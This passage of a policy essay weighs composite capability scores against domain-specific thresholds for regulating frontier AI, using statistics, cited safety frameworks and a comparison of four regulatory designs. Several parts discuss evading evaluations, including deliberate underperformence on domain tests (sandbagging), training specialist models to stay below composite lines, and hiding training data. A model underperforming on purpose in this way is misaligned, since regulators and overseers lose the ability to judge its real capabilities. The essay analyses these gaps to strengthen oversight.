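The opposite mistake, assuming that one threshold is still enough because the correlation hasn't changed, is more dangerous. Suppose the spread in overall capability and the residual spread both double in a new generation of models. The correlation is still .90, and a factor analysis would find no weakening of the general factor. But the chance that a model with an overall score of 0 is dangerous has risen from 1% to 13%.

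So a wider residual spread is a reason to reject a composite threshold, but a weaker general factor among frontier models isn't in itself. One kind of real differentiation would even reduce misses, though it would increase false alarms. If, above the average, each extra unit of overall capability added only .45 units of biology ability and the spread stayed at .44, a model right at the overall threshold would have a 10% chance of being dangerous instead of 41%.

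To make a decision, a regulator would need the residual spread in biology or cyber among models near the threshold. Zhu's .47 is for economic benchmarks and pools 96 weak and strong configurations, so the spread among the strongest could be wider. For example, a typical error of .70 among the strongest fifth and .39 among the rest would also give a pooled figure of .47. Some of the error is benchmark noise, so the true spread would be smaller than the measured one.

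The bell curve is least reliable for models deliberately trained to specialize. At a correlation of .90, a model with an overall score of 0 and a biology ability of 3 is almost seven residual standard deviations above what its overall score predicts. Under the bell curve, this should never happen, but a developer could build such a model by training it heavily on virology. Adding one such model to 99 ordinary ones would lower the correlation only from .90 to .86, so the problem can arise without the general factor weakening much.

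Published evaluations include few specialist models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI evaluations in academic papers, found 11 coding specialists among the 12,668 entries in its main analysis, and no models fine-tuned for medicine, law or education.

### The case for a single score

The best argument for a general measure is that models may have dangerous abilities nobody has identified yet, such as the unknown abilities Pachocki expects at lower pretraining loss. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* similarly says that frontier models are expected to have capabilities that developers can't readily predict in advance and may not discover right away. Domain tests can't reveal abilities they don't cover, but an overall score can at least show that a model is stronger than any before it.

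Ajeya Cotra of METR also supports a general measure. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around in many possible schemes for pacing development.

One objection, which Pachocki himself acknowledged, is that developers can't tell from a general alarm what to do. The alarm also works only if the unforeseen ability rises with general capability. If the two correlate at .50, the table's overall threshold of 1 would miss 61% of the models with that ability.

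The argument for a general measure is stronger for AI research, which draws on programming, mathematics, planning experiments and judging results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate minimum thresholds for cyber and biology, but bases the one for automated AI research on the overall rate of AI progress. A regulator would choose a measure of progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. Anterola and colleagues chose this approach because automated research isn't tied to one route to harm and could worsen many risks, including loss of control and concentration of power.

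The drawback of a single threshold, apart from the lag in any index, is that a model could speed up research through a narrow skill, such as writing faster training code, before its overall score moves much.

Few people want a composite score to decide everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, uses general capability to decide which companies' systems need outside audits. The audits would cover general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the record is 174 and the frontier has gained about 14 points a year, the cutoff would be about 160. The paper acknowledges that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores.

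A moving threshold like this doesn't need regular updates, but it can drop models that are still dangerous. If the frontier keeps advancing at its current pace, a model that scores 165 today would fall out of scope in about four months, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. According to the paper, very few systems would be in scope if progress slowed. If it slowed to 6 points a year, the threshold would be 168 instead of 160.

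*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) comes closer to letting an overall score determine restrictions. Its middle tier requires independent safety audits for systems that score above 75%, have stable abilities, and retain what they learn for 72 hours. Its top tier restricts deployment of systems that score above 90% and meet a higher bar for stability. The paper calls these numbers illustrative and argues that requiring several conditions makes the thresholds harder to game.

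That is true if developers want to qualify, but many would rather not when qualifying brings audits and restrictions. They can avoid these by failing any one condition. A system that scores 95% overall but forgets what it learned after three days would fall outside both tiers. A rule that imposes duties would be safer if any one sign of danger triggered them.

### The case for domain thresholds

The main reason for domain thresholds is that different dangers need different safeguards. A filter on virology questions can help stop someone from making a pathogen, but it does nothing to stop a model from attacking a power company, which requires a different safeguard, such as a limit on automated hacking. A developer can't tell from a composite score which safeguard to add.

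For cyber and biology, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the expected harm without AI. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage, for an expected harm of $10 million a year. If a publicly available model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $30 million, so the model adds $20 million.

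The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Limiting access to trusted users might reduce the added harm from $20 million to $5 million, while releasing the weights might triple it to $60 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same capability can call for different decisions.

The method also shows why averages can mislead. When an attack needs several steps, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If one model gives an attacker an 82% chance at each of five steps, the whole attack succeeds 37% of the time. If another model makes four steps certain but gives only a 10% chance at the fifth, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. A domain score that averages over skills would rate the two models equally, because both average 82%.

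An attacker might also combine models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that one model may be good at generating ideas and another at carrying them out, so that together they overcome obstacles neither could alone. Thresholds applied to one model at a time, whether general or domain-specific, are poorly suited to this risk.

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most companies already favor domain thresholds, which are more closely linked to danger than compute is and easier to measure than risk. It adds that capability thresholds alone can miss how people will use a system after release.

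Few of these thresholds have numbers, which is their main weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one version of Anthropic's framework 25% for how well it defined thresholds quantitatively. Only a threshold for AI research was fairly precise, and the framework didn't say how Anthropic would measure it. Anterola and colleagues tried to set numerical thresholds but found the evidence on biology too limited to support any number. They produced a cyber model, but many of its inputs are their own illustrative assumptions.

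Companies can also choose which domains to cover. Anterola and colleagues report that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a possible danger but postponed setting a threshold for it. Version 3.0 dropped the category without setting one. A long list of domains may encourage false confidence. Heim and Koessler warn that capability tests can seem exhaustive when they aren't, and that proving a model lacks an ability is especially difficult.

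### Four designs

A regulator could combine general and domain thresholds in several ways. The table compares four designs:

- **Composite line:** duties and safeguards depend only on the overall score.
- **Domain lines:** every model takes tests in biology, cyber and any other listed domain, and the results determine its safeguards.
- **Composite screen:** only models above a fairly low overall score take the domain tests.
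- **Screen with a specialist route:** models below the screen also take the relevant test if their training data or purpose suggests a dangerous specialty.

| | Composite line | Domain lines | Composite screen | Screen with a specialist route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed dangers | Specialists, and many models just below the line | Dangers without a test | Specialists below the screen, and dangers without a test | Undeclared specialists, and dangers without a test |
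| False alarms | Strong models without a dangerous skill | Grow with each added domain | Fewer, because weaker models skip the tests | Slightly more, from harmless specialist tools |
| Cost | Lowest | Highest | Moderate | Moderate, plus checks on specialist developers |
| Legal certainty | Good, if the law fixes the version of the index | Poor while thresholds lack numbers | Good on who must test, poor on what counts as failing | The same, plus a dispute over what "specialized" means |
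| Gaming | Specialize below the line | Underperform on one domain test | Underperform on a domain test, or stay below the screen | Hide training data or purpose |
| Obsolescence | Slow, but the benchmarks need replacing | Fast where domain tests reach their ceilings | The screen lasts longer than the tests | The list of specialties also needs updating |

Suppose each domain test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and the errors are independent. With three domains, 14% of safe models get at least one false alarm, and with eight domains 34% do. If a screen lets half of all models skip the tests, those figures roughly halve. A threshold on the composite score also produces many false alarms. When the overall and biology thresholds are both set at 1, 27% of the models above the overall threshold lack dangerous biology ability if the correlation between the two scores is .90, and 49% do if it is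 .68.

Screening models by overall score adds misses, because a dangerous model is caught only if it scores above the screen and the domain test then flags it. Suppose the biology test misses 10% of the dangerous models that take it. Compared with testing every model, testing only those with above-average overall scores would miss less than one percentage point more at a correlation of .90, but about eight points more at .68. A wider residual spread therefore makes the screen less worthwhile, and could justify lowering it or testing every model.

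The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may deliberately test more models than necessary, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. Some also decide in advance to run fuller tests once a model has improved by a certain amount or a certain time has passed, however safe the model seems.

Automated comparisons with older models take days, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Each round of tests for specific dangerous skills takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. At two weeks per domain, testing 100 models in three domains would take 600 team-weeks. A screen that exempted half the models from these tests would save 300 team-weeks. Under any of these designs, studies that measure how much a model helps real people may be too expensive to run on every model.

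A composite score offers more legal certainty, because a developer can check it against a published number more easily than it can decide whether help is "significant". Companies can also define thresholds for the same domain differently. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the harm it would add. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

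A clear threshold can still be the wrong one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds draw sharp boundaries and favor what regulators can measure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no compute threshold and defines frontier AI to include models at the frontier of specialized domains. This covers specialized models regardless of how much compute they used, but a developer couldn't tell from the definition alone whether a new model counts.

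Capability rules also take effect late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training or deployment. A regulator who wants earlier notice therefore still has to rely on compute or a forecast of the overall score.

Heim and Koessler warn that companies can design models to do badly on tests while keeping the abilities being tested. This is probably a bigger problem for domain tests than for a composite score, because a company that sells a general assistant loses customers if the assistant looks weak at programming and mathematics, but loses very little if it looks weak at making pathogens. The easier way to evade a composite threshold is to build a specialist model that is dangerous in one domain, without improving its general abilities.

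In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". A composite score lasts longer than a single-domain test because new benchmarks can replace those that reach their ceilings.

On balance, the screen with a specialist route is the best of the four options for a regulator that can't test every model thoroughly. Companies already do something similar. The Frontier Model Forum reports that they typically skip full assessments for models well below the frontier on broad benchmarks. Some developers also skip them for models below a set compute level, except for models with specialized capabilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

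### A biology specialist and a strong generalist

A company could train a language model further on virology papers and laboratory protocols, giving it a biology ability of 2.5 but an overall score of only −0.5. A composite threshold of 1 would miss this model by a wide margin, and a screen at 0 would also miss it, even if the correlation across ordinary models is .90. Lowering the screen to −1 would catch it, but then 84% of models would need domain tests.

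Separate thresholds for each domain would catch a mediocre model trained on virology if the law required biology tests for every model, including mediocre ones. A rule based on specialist training would catch it with less testing, because the virology training would trigger a biology test. The model wouldn't need a cyber test unless there was another reason for one.

The trigger should be based on the amount of biological training, not its share of the total, since even a small share of a very large training run can be a large amount. Compute is a poor trigger for specialist tools. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures take about one-hundredth as much compute to train as general-purpose models, and that other factors, such as data quality, matter much more for their capabilities. A low compute threshold would therefore cover many harmless laboratories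 and could still miss a small model trained on unusually dangerous data.

With so many developers in scope, the first step should be light, perhaps a notification and a few days of automated biology tests. Only models with worrying results would need laboratory experts and stronger safeguards. For a protein tool that can't hold a conversation, the test would have to measure how much it helps a trained biologist rather than a beginner.

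A generalist with an overall score of 2.5 would have a 99.8% chance of being over the biology threshold at a correlation of .90, 83% at .68, and 61% at .50. With three domains and unrelated residuals, its chance of being over at least one threshold would be 99.5% at .68 and 94% at .50. The overall score is therefore enough to justify close scrutiny, and probably some temporary safeguards while testing continues.

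A single threshold isn't enough to choose the permanent safeguards. At .68, the generalist still has a 17% chance of being below the biology threshold. If it is below, blocking its answers to biology questions would burden researchers for little benefit. Domain tests can show which protections to keep.

A model with strong general capabilities should still have some duties after passing all the tests, because the tests may be outdated or may not cover the danger. For example, Zinner describes Anthropic's November announcement about AI research, when the company had met its threshold even though, in its view, Claude Mythos 5.2 had not. A rule based only on the assessment of that model would have required nothing new. Notification, incident reporting, protection against theft and access for outside testers should therefore depend on the overall score, even when a model passes every domain test.
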